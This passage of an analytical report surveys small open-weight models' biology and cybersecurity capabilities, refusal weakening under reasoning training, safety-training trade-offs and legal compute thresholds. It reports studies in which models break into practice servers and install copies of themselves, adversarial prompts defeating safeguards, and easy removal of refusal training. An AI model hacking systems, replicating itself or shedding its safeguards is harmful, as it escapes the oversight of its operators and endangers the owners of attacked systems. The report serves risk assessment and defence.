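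Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The trial was too small to support this conclusion, and it had no group working without a model, so it cannot measure how much either model helped. Averages may also be the wrong measure when the concern is a rare person who does unusually well, and one in ten participants got a substantial score. Both models are far larger than any that fits on a gaming graphics card, so the result is weak evidence about small models.

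People with laboratory training could benefit more than novices, because they already have the practical skill and may lack only specific knowledge. Written tests may also show how much a model could help them more accurately than they do for novices. But small models are weakest at recalling rare facts, so a trained person would probably gain less from gpt-oss-20b than its mathematics scores suggest, unless the model could look those facts up.

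## Cybersecurity tests: short tasks and long operations

Small open models can recognise many software flaws when given the right file, and the best of them can break into an easy practice server. They still raise too many false alarms to scan large projects alone, and they often fail in operations with many steps. Estimates from 2026 put the largest open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, but don't cover small ones.

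### Why hacking skill may follow coding skill

Much security work consists of reading and writing code and typing commands, which a language model can do. Many results are also easy to check. In a capture-the-flag challenge, finding the hidden text proves that the player got in. Nordio and Lotto (2026), in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*, add that these challenges run in isolated environments that behave the same way every time. In reinforcement learning, a developer can reward a model for finding the text, much as DeepSeek rewarded correct answers in mathematics.

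An announcement from the Chinese company Z.ai, whose GLM models are among the strongest open ones, offers some support for the link. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 under the title "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities" and said that all its gains over GLM-5.2 came from further training of the same base model. The word "emergent" suggests that security skill came along with coding skill, but these statements do not show how much of the extra training was on security tasks.

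A model needs more than coding skill to complete a long attack. Most of gpt-oss-120b's failures in OpenAI's tests were general ones, such as giving up early. Some security work is also hard to check. If a model reports a flaw in a program, someone has to study the code or write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) to find out whether the report is right.

### How far large open models trail

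The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models in cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, both of which need a server to run.

Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws or working out what a program does. AISI considers 18 of the tasks suitable for technical people with little security experience and 8 suitable only for experts, with the rest in between. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

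AISI also uses simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. One simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6's progress up to step 11 and then stalled. Over ten runs, it got about as far as the older Opus 4.5.

The table sets these results beside those of the US centre CAISI and Epoch AI.

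| Tester | Open model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | just under 7 |
| AISI | V4-Pro | 32-step network attack | more than 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | several security tests combined | 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 |

In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed by the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's October figure is longer than AISI's for short tasks. It comes from different tests and a newer model, so it does not show that the gap has widened again. But AISI had warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

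The longer lag on the network attack is unsurprising, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If the steps are independent, a model that succeeds at 99% of them finishes a four-step task 96% of the time, and one that succeeds at 95% finishes it 81% of the time. Over 32 steps, the figures are 72% and 19%. Real models can retry a failed step, which reduces the effect.

AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it cannot keep a long plan going.

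A test's rules can also exaggerate a gap on long tasks. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) ran 26 models on defensive security tasks with a limit on the number of messages. A model that reached the limit scored zero, even for the parts it had finished. When they relaxed the limit, open models got the highest scores, and one could match the best closed models at less than a tenth of the cost. AISI counts every completed step, so its results do not have this problem.

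CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show that a model's mathematics score reveals little about how well it can do the hardest security work. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how powerful an exploit the model can build from each.

| Test, % | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
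| Hard capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 scores within a point of Mythos Preview in mathematics, where all four models are close to full marks, but less than half as high on ExploitBench. The gap seems smaller in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws.

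### The lag as preparation time

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. When a closed model reaches a new level of skill, defenders with access to it can find and fix flaws before anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards. Anthropic followed this reasoning in April 2026 when it limited access to Mythos Preview. According to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits to finding and patching flaws in critical software.

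Defenders do not get the whole lag. The time they have to spare is

$$M = L - (a + f + u)$$

where *L* is the lag, *a* is the wait before defenders get access, *f* is the time they need to find and fix flaws, and *u* is the time users take to install the fixes. Suppose the lag is five months, defenders get access immediately, and fixing and installing take three months each. *M* is then −1, so attackers with an open model have a month in which some users are still exposed.

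A published fix can help attackers because it shows them where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published these fixes but not yet delivered them to users. An attacker who works from published fixes does not need a model that can discover flaws, so finding flaws early does little for defenders if the updates arrive slowly.

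The argument also assumes that criminals cannot misuse the closed model in the meantime and that open developers will not suddenly catch up. Developers can lengthen the lag by delaying the release of a model's weights, but so far they have lengthened it only slightly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it would delay GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls.

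*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that open models have advanced so far that restricting closed ones no longer matters much. CAISI's ExploitBench scores count against this view, at least for building exploits. A restriction that lasts only a few months is still useful if defenders patch a lot in that time.

For most purposes, defenders should plan around the shorter lag of large open models, because an attacker can rent a server to run them. AISI estimates that a full run on one of its simulated networks costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at list prices. Small models matter more for attackers who don't want an account with a hosting company, or who want to run the model on a computer they have broken into.

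### Recognising a flaw in selected code

Fort founded AISLE, a company that sells AI-based flaw detection, and thinks Anthropic overstated how much this work depends on a restricted model. Mythos Preview had found a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that had gone unnoticed for 17 years. Fort gave eight cheaper models the function containing the flaw, with some background on how the system uses that function. All eight recognised the flaw. They included Qwen3-32B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and the smallest of the eight, gpt-oss-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token.

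Only gpt-oss-120b fully explained a subtler flaw in the related system OpenBSD. Qwen3-32B described the code as robust, and Fort gave gpt-oss-20b a C. The FreeBSD flaw is of a common, well-documented type, so success on it is weak evidence that a model can handle unusual flaws.

The main objection is that Fort had done the hardest part himself by choosing the code. FreeBSD's core has about 35,000 files, and a model that can recognise a flaw in one function may never look at that function in practice. Fort acknowledges this and calls his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. Some of his prompts also hinted at what to look for.

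False alarms are another problem, because a model that called all code flawed would have passed the original test. After a reader pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the corrected code, Fort tested several models on that version. gpt-oss-20b raised a false alarm in all three runs, as did the much larger DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, while gpt-oss-120b raised none.

Fort did not ask the models to build a working exploit. They could discuss how one might work, but none found the method Mythos Preview had used to get around the main practical obstacle. Several suggested other approaches, which nobody tested.

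### Searching whole files and projects

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, tested five models on the same FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws but gave them the whole file instead of the function. Each model had eight runs per flaw, and none of the 80 runs produced a fully correct account of the flaw. The models did better with the single function, although they still missed parts of the explanation. The five included Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so small size was not the cause of the failures.

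Fort had published a partial answer three days earlier. *System Over Model* describes a simple program that has a model summarise a file, look for flaws, and then review each finding several times. The next table compares the results for the FreeBSD flaw with those for the single function. "Corrected code passed" means the model did not report the flaw in the fixed code.

| Model | Function alone: flaw found | Function alone: corrected code passed | Whole file with program: flaw found | Whole file with program: corrected code passed |
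|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The repeated reviews seem to have eliminated gpt-oss-20b's false alarm, but three runs per model is a very small sample. Semgrep simply asked the models to find the flaw, whereas Fort's prompts included worked examples and questions suited to this type of error, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Fort's table does not include the OpenBSD flaw. The program also found only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier discovered in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

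Fort then ran the program over all of FreeBSD's core with GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic reviews. He examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with coding assistants, and several were real. FreeBSD's developers had confirmed at least one by the time he published. All of his experiments cost less than $100 in total. They show that a cheap model can find new flaws in well-studied software, but a person and other AI tools still had to separate the real flaws from the other findings.

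The number of files explains why false alarms matter so much. If a share *π* of files contain a flaw, a model detects a share *s* of those, and it raises a false alarm on a share *f* of the sound files, then the share of its reports that are right is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 35 of 35,000 files have a flaw and a model detects two-thirds of them, or 23. If it also flags 1% of the files without flaws, that adds 350 false reports, and only 6% of its reports are correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises the share of correct reports to 40%. On a large project, a lower false-alarm rate can therefore help more than better detection.

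An independent test of Fort's program found this problem. *System Over Model, Tested*, by clearbluejar, a security trainer who sells a course on such methods, applied the program to about 50 FreeBSD files with gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B. Both models missed the known flaw at first. On repeated runs over the file that contained it, Gemma found it 17 times out of 17, and gpt-oss-20b's reviews kept it in 11 of 14. The first misses had been bad luck, but false alarms remained a problem. Gemma's first run ended with 30 findings, only one of which was a real defect.

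clearbluejar then had the model check whether an attacker could actually reach each supposed flaw. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and gpt-oss-20b's from 21 to 4, without retraining either model. The remaining ones still needed checking by hand. Larger models have the same weakness. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports high false-alarm rates for eight frontier models when they could read an application's source code.

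clearbluejar's test also has a small result on long reasoning. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters told the flawed file from the corrected one both with its reasoning switched on and with it switched off. This was one easy flaw, but it suggests that recognising a familiar error may not need a long chain of thought.

AISLE later ran a much larger test, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten models the files containing 95 real flaws in eight projects, without describing the flaws. Each model had four attempts, and an automatic judge counted a finding only if it matched the original flaw's location, cause and effect. gpt-oss-20b found 40 flaws, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found 50 and gpt-oss-120b found 52. A small closed OpenAI model found the most, 65.

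The programming language made a large difference. The middle-ranking models found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript and 63% in PHP, two languages common on websites, but only 31% in C, the language of most operating systems. Simecek and colleagues suggest that a flaw in C often depends on code spread over many places, whereas the evidence for a web flaw is more often in the file itself.

On average, a single attempt found 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four attempts. Repeated attempts by one model tended to miss the same flaws, so mixing models worked better. Twelve attempts split among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four attempts by the best single model found 65 for $128.

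These scores don't show how far small models trail the frontier, because Simecek and colleagues tested no frontier model. They also did not check whether the unmatched findings were real, so the test gives no false-alarm rate. AISLE's own AI system discovered all 95 flaws, so the set may favour kinds that language models find easily. Some models could also have seen the published descriptions in training.

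A small model also needs less help from a person if a stronger model plans its work. In *Beyond Fable*, the security researcher Nohl ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a laptop to review two web applications. A Claude model divided the review into small steps, using only file names and similar information, and later merged the results into a report. Qwen reported 49 problems in one application and 34 in the other, compared with 43 and 26 for Claude Opus 4.6. These are raw counts of findings, not confirmed flaws.

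Good surrounding software can help strong models more than weak ones. When Nohl replaced one long prompt with several short ones, Claude's findings on the first application rose from 22 to 43, while a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters went from 12 to 17.

### Breaking in and carrying on

To attack a system, a model has to run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Small models sometimes fail at running commands. For *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (2026), McGrath planned to test gpt-oss-20b on a practice web shop but dropped the model, along with two smaller ones, because it did not call its tools reliably. McGrath had deliberately kept the tool instructions short and expects that better ones would help.

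Small models also lose track during long tasks. Every command adds its output to the text the model has to read, and failed attempts accumulate. Nordio and Lotto tried to prevent this with two very small Gemma models that fit in 6 gigabytes of memory. One copy of the model planned the attack and kept short summaries, while another carried out the attempts, starting fresh each time.

On puzzles from a contest for secondary-school students, the planner raised the larger model's success rate from 23% to 39%. Four ordinary attempts solved 38%, using about a quarter more tokens, so much of the gain came from trying more often. The smaller model did worse with the planner than with three ordinary attempts. The larger model failed to solve about 58% of the puzzles either with or without the planner.

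*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on complete operations by models near 30 billion parameters. A model had to break into a practice server, take full control of it, and set up a working copy of itself there, without human help. The server had one easily exploited flaw and no defences. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

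| Model | Runs | Took full control | Set up a working copy | Share of successful break-ins that led to a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 30% |

Breaking in was often easier than finishing the task. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B took control more often than the 27-billion-parameter model but finished less than half as often. The 27-billion-parameter model uses all its parameters for each token, which may help with long tasks, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses only 3 billion. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B still did far better than its predecessor of the same size, so small models were improving quickly at this kind of work.

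Qwen3.6-27B finished 33% of its runs, the same share as GPT-5.4, a closed model from March 2026. The best closed model from 2025 in the test finished 16%, while Opus 4.6, from February 2026, finished 81%. With 48 runs for the Qwen model and 36 for GPT-5.4, the true rates could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%, so the tie is only approximate. The closed models also used different software and had to copy the 122-billion-parameter model, because they have no access to their own weights.

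Air and colleagues then gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a rented machine. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it broke into three more practice servers, each with a different flaw, with each copy of the model attacking the next server. This shows that a model on one data-centre graphics card can chain simple attacks, but real networks have people and programs that watch for intruders.

Small models can already help both attackers and defenders find common flaws in web code, if the surrounding software chooses the code, repeats the search and filters the results. That software can compensate when a model finds a flaw only some of the time, but not when the model never understands the flaw, as with much of the C code in AISLE's test. AISI's and CAISI's comparisons include no model that fits on one gaming card. Even the larger GLM-5.2 stalled on AISI's 32-step network and built far weaker exploits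 than Mythos Preview, so small models probably still can't carry out long attacks or build exploits for well-protected software.

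## Safeguards and legal thresholds that apply to small open models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users, filter answers or close accounts, and anyone with the weights can try to remove the model's trained refusals. Many small reasoning models already refuse few harmful requests, because training on mathematics and code tends to weaken refusals. Extra safety training can restore refusals, and the best recent methods reduce reasoning accuracy only slightly. European and Californian law both set training-compute thresholds, but small models fall well below them.

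### Protections that depend on hosting

A company that hosts a model handles every request, so it can watch for misuse, block dangerous questions and answers with a separate filter, ban users, fix weaknesses and withdraw the model. AISI points out that developers permanently lose these options when they publish the weights. Other companies that host the model can add their own filters, but someone who downloads it can run it without any.

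Two protections stay with the weights: training the model to refuse harmful requests, and filtering its training data so that it never learns certain dangerous facts. AISI warns that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, and safeguards hardly hindered its own cybersecurity tests of large open models. Filtering should be harder to undo, because removing refusals does not supply missing facts, though further training or a web search might. One discouraging result is that gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology tests even though OpenAI had filtered some of its biology data. A stricter filter might work better.

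DeepSeek's tests of R1 show how much a hosted service can depend on its filter. The filter checks each question against a keyword list and sends suspicious conversations to DeepSeek-V3, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. For the tests, the company wrote 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics, half in Chinese and half in English. It asked them directly, then again inside adversarial prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its safety training. GPT-4o sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and refused. The percentages in the table come from the paper *DeepSeek-R1*.

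| Model | Direct: unsafe | Direct: refused | Adversarial: unsafe | Adversarial: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| V3 alone | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |

Under adversarial prompts, the filter cut R1's unsafe answers from 85.9% to 4.3%, almost entirely by blocking them. The share of safe answers that were not refusals fell from 12.2% to 8.4%. Someone who runs R1 privately gets the model without this filter.

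R1 and V3 share a base model, but without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to adversarial prompts more than twice as often as V3. Reasoning training may have made R1 easier to manipulate, although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

These figures are all for the full R1. For its small distilled models, DeepSeek reported only mathematics, science and programming scores. The small models also did not receive R1's safety training, which came in R1's last round of reinforcement learning, after DeepSeek had produced the data used to train them.

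### How reasoning training affects refusals

The distilled models are much less safe than R1. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested them all on StrongReject, a set of about 310 requests that a model should refuse. R1 gave safe responses to 84.7%, while the distilled models ranged from 19.2% for the smallest to 55.3% for the largest, with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at 50.5%. The automatic judge examined the chain of thought as well as the answer, so a refusal could still count as unsafe if the reasoning before it contained harmful detail.

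How safely a model responds depends on its training as well as its size. QwQ-32B-Preview gave safe responses to 97.1% of the same requests, and a later version of Sky-T1 to 51.4%. Both have 32 billion parameters and started from the same Qwen chat model, so the difference must come from how their developers trained them. Even QwQ-32B-Preview responded safely to only 64.0% of a set of adversarial prompts.

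Comparing a model before and after reasoning training gives more direct evidence. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, put 1,000 harmful questions to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and to s1.1-32B, the version of s1-32B that learned from R1's reasoning. The share of harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 60.4% after training on only 1,000 examples unrelated to safety. The test includes some mild questions, such as one asking for a Spanish swear word, so the figure does not mean the model gave dangerous help 60% of the time.

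Huang and colleagues also report 50.7% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and treat it as a rise from the same 16.7%. But DeepSeek built that model from Qwen2.5-32B, the version without Alibaba's chat training, so distillation may have failed to teach refusals rather than removed existing ones.

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) found the same weakening across several model families, at sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The original models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of the StrongReject requests, while their reasoning versions did so for 60% to 95%. Some of the reasoning versions were trained only by reinforcement learning, so imitating another model's reasoning is not the only cause of the weakening. Yong and Bach cut off every chain of thought at 500 tokens, so the rates could differ at normal length.

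The models could still identify harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to label each request safe or unsafe, they were right 95% to 99% of the time. Jiang and colleagues found that all six distilled models responded safely to at least 95% of StrongReject requests when the chain of thought was empty. Reasoning training therefore seems to leave much of the ability to refuse intact but make models less likely to use it. Switching off the reasoning is a poor remedy because it also removes the advantage in mathematics, and a developer cannot make people who have the weights keep it off.

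Distillation can weaken refusals even when the training data contains no long reasoning. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports this effect in several model families after distillation on ordinary, harmless instructions. Adding safety reasoning to the distillation data helps but may not close the safety gap between student and teacher. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that students trained this way still differed from their teachers in safety, and attributes some of their unsafe answers to behavior carried over from the base model.

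These findings may not apply to gpt-oss-20b. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that R1-Distill-Llama-8B sometimes decides in its first sentence whether to refuse, while gpt-oss-20b decides gradually. The paper suggests that distilled models may copy the form of careful reasoning without all of its function.

### What safety training costs

Huang and colleagues tried to restore refusals in three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, using two sets of 1,000 examples each. One set paired harmful questions with a short, fixed line of reasoning and a refusal. The other came from SafeChain, a collection by Jiang and colleagues in which a distilled R1 model reasons at length before giving a safe answer. LIMO is another model trained on a small set of reasoning examples.

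| Model | Safety examples | Harmful answers, % | GPQA Diamond, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | short refusals | 60.4 → 0.8 | 58.6 → 35.4 |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 60.4 → 30.8 | 58.6 → 51.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | short refusals | 50.7 → 6.3 | 55.6 → 40.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SafeChain | 50.7 → 42.1 | 55.6 → 54.5 |
| LIMO | short refusals | 29.5 → 1.2 | 49.5 → 34.8 |
| LIMO | SafeChain | 29.5 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 41.4 |

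Huang and colleagues call the accuracy lost to safety training a "safety tax". Training s1.1-32B on short refusals made it very safe but lowered its average on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500 from 63.4% to 32.5%. The original chat model averaged 40.8%, so the safety training removed all of the gain from reasoning training. Training on SafeChain instead lowered the average by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the safety test questions.

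Jiang and colleagues had reported that SafeChain preserves reasoning. After training on it, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored about the same on MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench and solved two fewer AIME problems. But its share of safe responses on StrongReject rose only from 36.4% to 53.4%. Both studies found that SafeChain gives modest protection, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered only two fewer GPQA Diamond questions correctly after SafeChain training, perhaps because the examples resemble the reasoning that DeepSeek's models had already learned from.

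Later methods of safety training have reduced the loss in reasoning ability. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains a model on safe answers it wrote itself, compared several methods on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The model's average reasoning score was 67.7% before safety training and between 62.9% and 67.6% after, depending on the method. Yong and Bach mixed safety examples into the reasoning data instead of adding them afterwards. Trained on about 50 safety examples and the usual 1,000 reasoning examples, a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 refused more than 95% of harmful requests and lost no accuracy on GPQA Diamond or MATH-500.

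Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tackle the conflict between safety and reasoning inside each training step. Let *g_s* be the change to the weights that would most improve safety, and *g_r* the change that would most improve reasoning. If the two point in partly opposite directions, the method removes the part of *g_s* that works against *g_r*:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

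Suppose a model has only two weights, with *g_r* = (1, 0) and *g_s* = (−1, 2). The safety change would push the first weight the wrong way for reasoning. The formula turns it into (0, 2), which keeps the safety change to the second weight and leaves the first alone. The guarantee holds only approximately, because training steps are not infinitely small.

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's average over eight safety measures rose from 60.8 to 94.3, while its average for mathematics, programming and general knowledge rose from 73.4 to 73.8. (Sun and colleagues report a starting safety average of 65.8, but the eight scores in their table average 60.8.) The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 44.0 to 92.8 on safety and lost less than a point on the other subjects.

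After the training, that 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 47.7% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 4.7%. When Sun and colleagues added harmless examples, the rate fell to 22.3%, but safety on two of the tests slipped from 99.0% to 96.1%. A model that refuses a fifth of such requests is annoying to use, which gives developers a reason to skip the training and users a reason to undo it.

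It therefore costs a developer little to make a small reasoning model good at refusing harmful requests. These refusals protect people who use the model unmodified, including customers of a company that builds a product on it. They do much less to stop someone determined to misuse it, and DeepSeek warns that further fine-tuning can undo a public model's protections.

### Two assessments of GLM-5.2

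In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2, a large open model from June 2026, refused most of 30 cybersecurity requests with an openly malicious purpose. It never refused on 10 tasks that involved building working exploits but did not state a malicious purpose, so the wording of a request can affect refusal more than the skill required. The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

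The non-profit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cybersecurity test on it. SaferAI's result seems to conflict with CAISI's, but SaferAI's tasks may have been more like CAISI's exploit exercises than CAISI's openly malicious requests.

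CAISI used only prompts and did not alter the weights, so its figures are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Neither assessment covers a model that fits on one gaming graphics card, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of them regardless of the model's size.

### Small models and the compute thresholds

Some laws use the computation spent on training to decide which models need extra scrutiny. A standard estimate for pretraining is

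$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters used for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. The factor is 6 because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Alibaba gives 18 trillion tokens as the size of the Qwen2.5 training set. For the 32.5-billion-parameter model behind both R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and s1-32B, the estimate is

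$$6 \times 32.5 \times 10^{9} \times 18 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. The table compares this with the cost of the reasoning training and with the two legal thresholds. The figure for s1-32B is an upper limit, which assumes that its chips ran at full speed throughout.

| Training | Operations | Share of 10²⁵ (EU) | Share of 10²⁶ (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 3.5% |
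| Fine-tuning R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, three passes | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 0.025% | 0.0025% |
| Fine-tuning s1-32B | at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.00025% | 0.000025% |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1's base | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3.3% |

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, test the model adversarially and report serious incidents. The Act also counts computation used to generate synthetic training data, including data for distillation, but this adds little. Even with all of R1's own training included, the total for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is only about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. A model the size of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would need about 51 trillion pretraining tokens to reach the threshold.

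The European Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. Developers of smaller general-purpose models also have some duties, such as adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of their training data, but the Act exempts open models from much of the technical documentation. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if they change it substantially. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a change as substantial if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The fine-tuning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used less than a thousandth of that computation.

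California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning. Their developers must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Training Qwen2.5-32B took about one twenty-eighth of the threshold computation.

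Thresholds lowered enough to include s1-32B would also include Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the ordinary chat model it came from. The two models took almost exactly the same amount of computation to train, but s1-32B scored 30 points higher on AIME 2024. Training computation also leaves out the computation used for long chains of thought and repeated attempts, which raise a model's performance in use.

A fixed threshold also covers less over time, because better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Even at the older estimate of a threefold reduction each year, developers could match a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, well below California's threshold.

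The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cybersecurity risks of certain closed frontier models does not appear to cover open models so far.

### Whether caution at leading companies is enough

Leading companies can delay a dangerous model, limit who uses it or add filters. These measures are arguably not enough, because they cover only the companies' own models. If Anthropic restricts a model, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no duty to do the same. Leading companies do have some indirect influence on open models, because open developers learn from closed models' outputs and OpenAI publishes open models itself.

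The case also assumes that open developers soon catch up. They have done so in contest mathematics, and on broader measures the best models that run on a single gaming card trail the frontier by roughly 6 to 13 months. Defenders of the current approach reply that new dangers appear first at the frontier, so caution there matters most and gives everyone else time to prepare. This is a good reason for leading companies to be careful, but it implies that the protection is temporary. A delay of a few months may be enough to fix a software flaw, but preparing for a new biological threat can take years.

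Another premise, and the best-supported part of the case, is that nobody can withdraw a published model or guarantee its safeguards. Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that broadly defeat the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developers of closed models can correct such weaknesses for every user at once.

The weakest premise is that the skills that spread are dangerous. Small models recall rare facts poorly and often fail at long attacks, so a model can match o1 in mathematics without being much help to an attacker. That could change as small models improve, and large open models are already more capable. Small models are also harder to police because people can run them on their own graphics cards, where no hosting company can notice misuse or cut off the user.

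Open models also help defenders. AISI notes that organisations can run them without sending data to outsiders, adapt them to their own needs and use them for safety research that requires access to the weights. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

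Both can be right about different risks. A small model that finds common flaws in web code probably helps a software company at least as much as an attacker, provided the company uses it first. This reasoning is weaker in biology, where a defender gains little from knowing how to make a pathogen and can't just install a fix. The benefits to defenders are therefore a reason to publish many small models, but they don't show that every one is safe to publish. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained the model for misuse and tested the result. Neither the EU's nor California's threshold would require such a test for a model the size of QwQ-32B.
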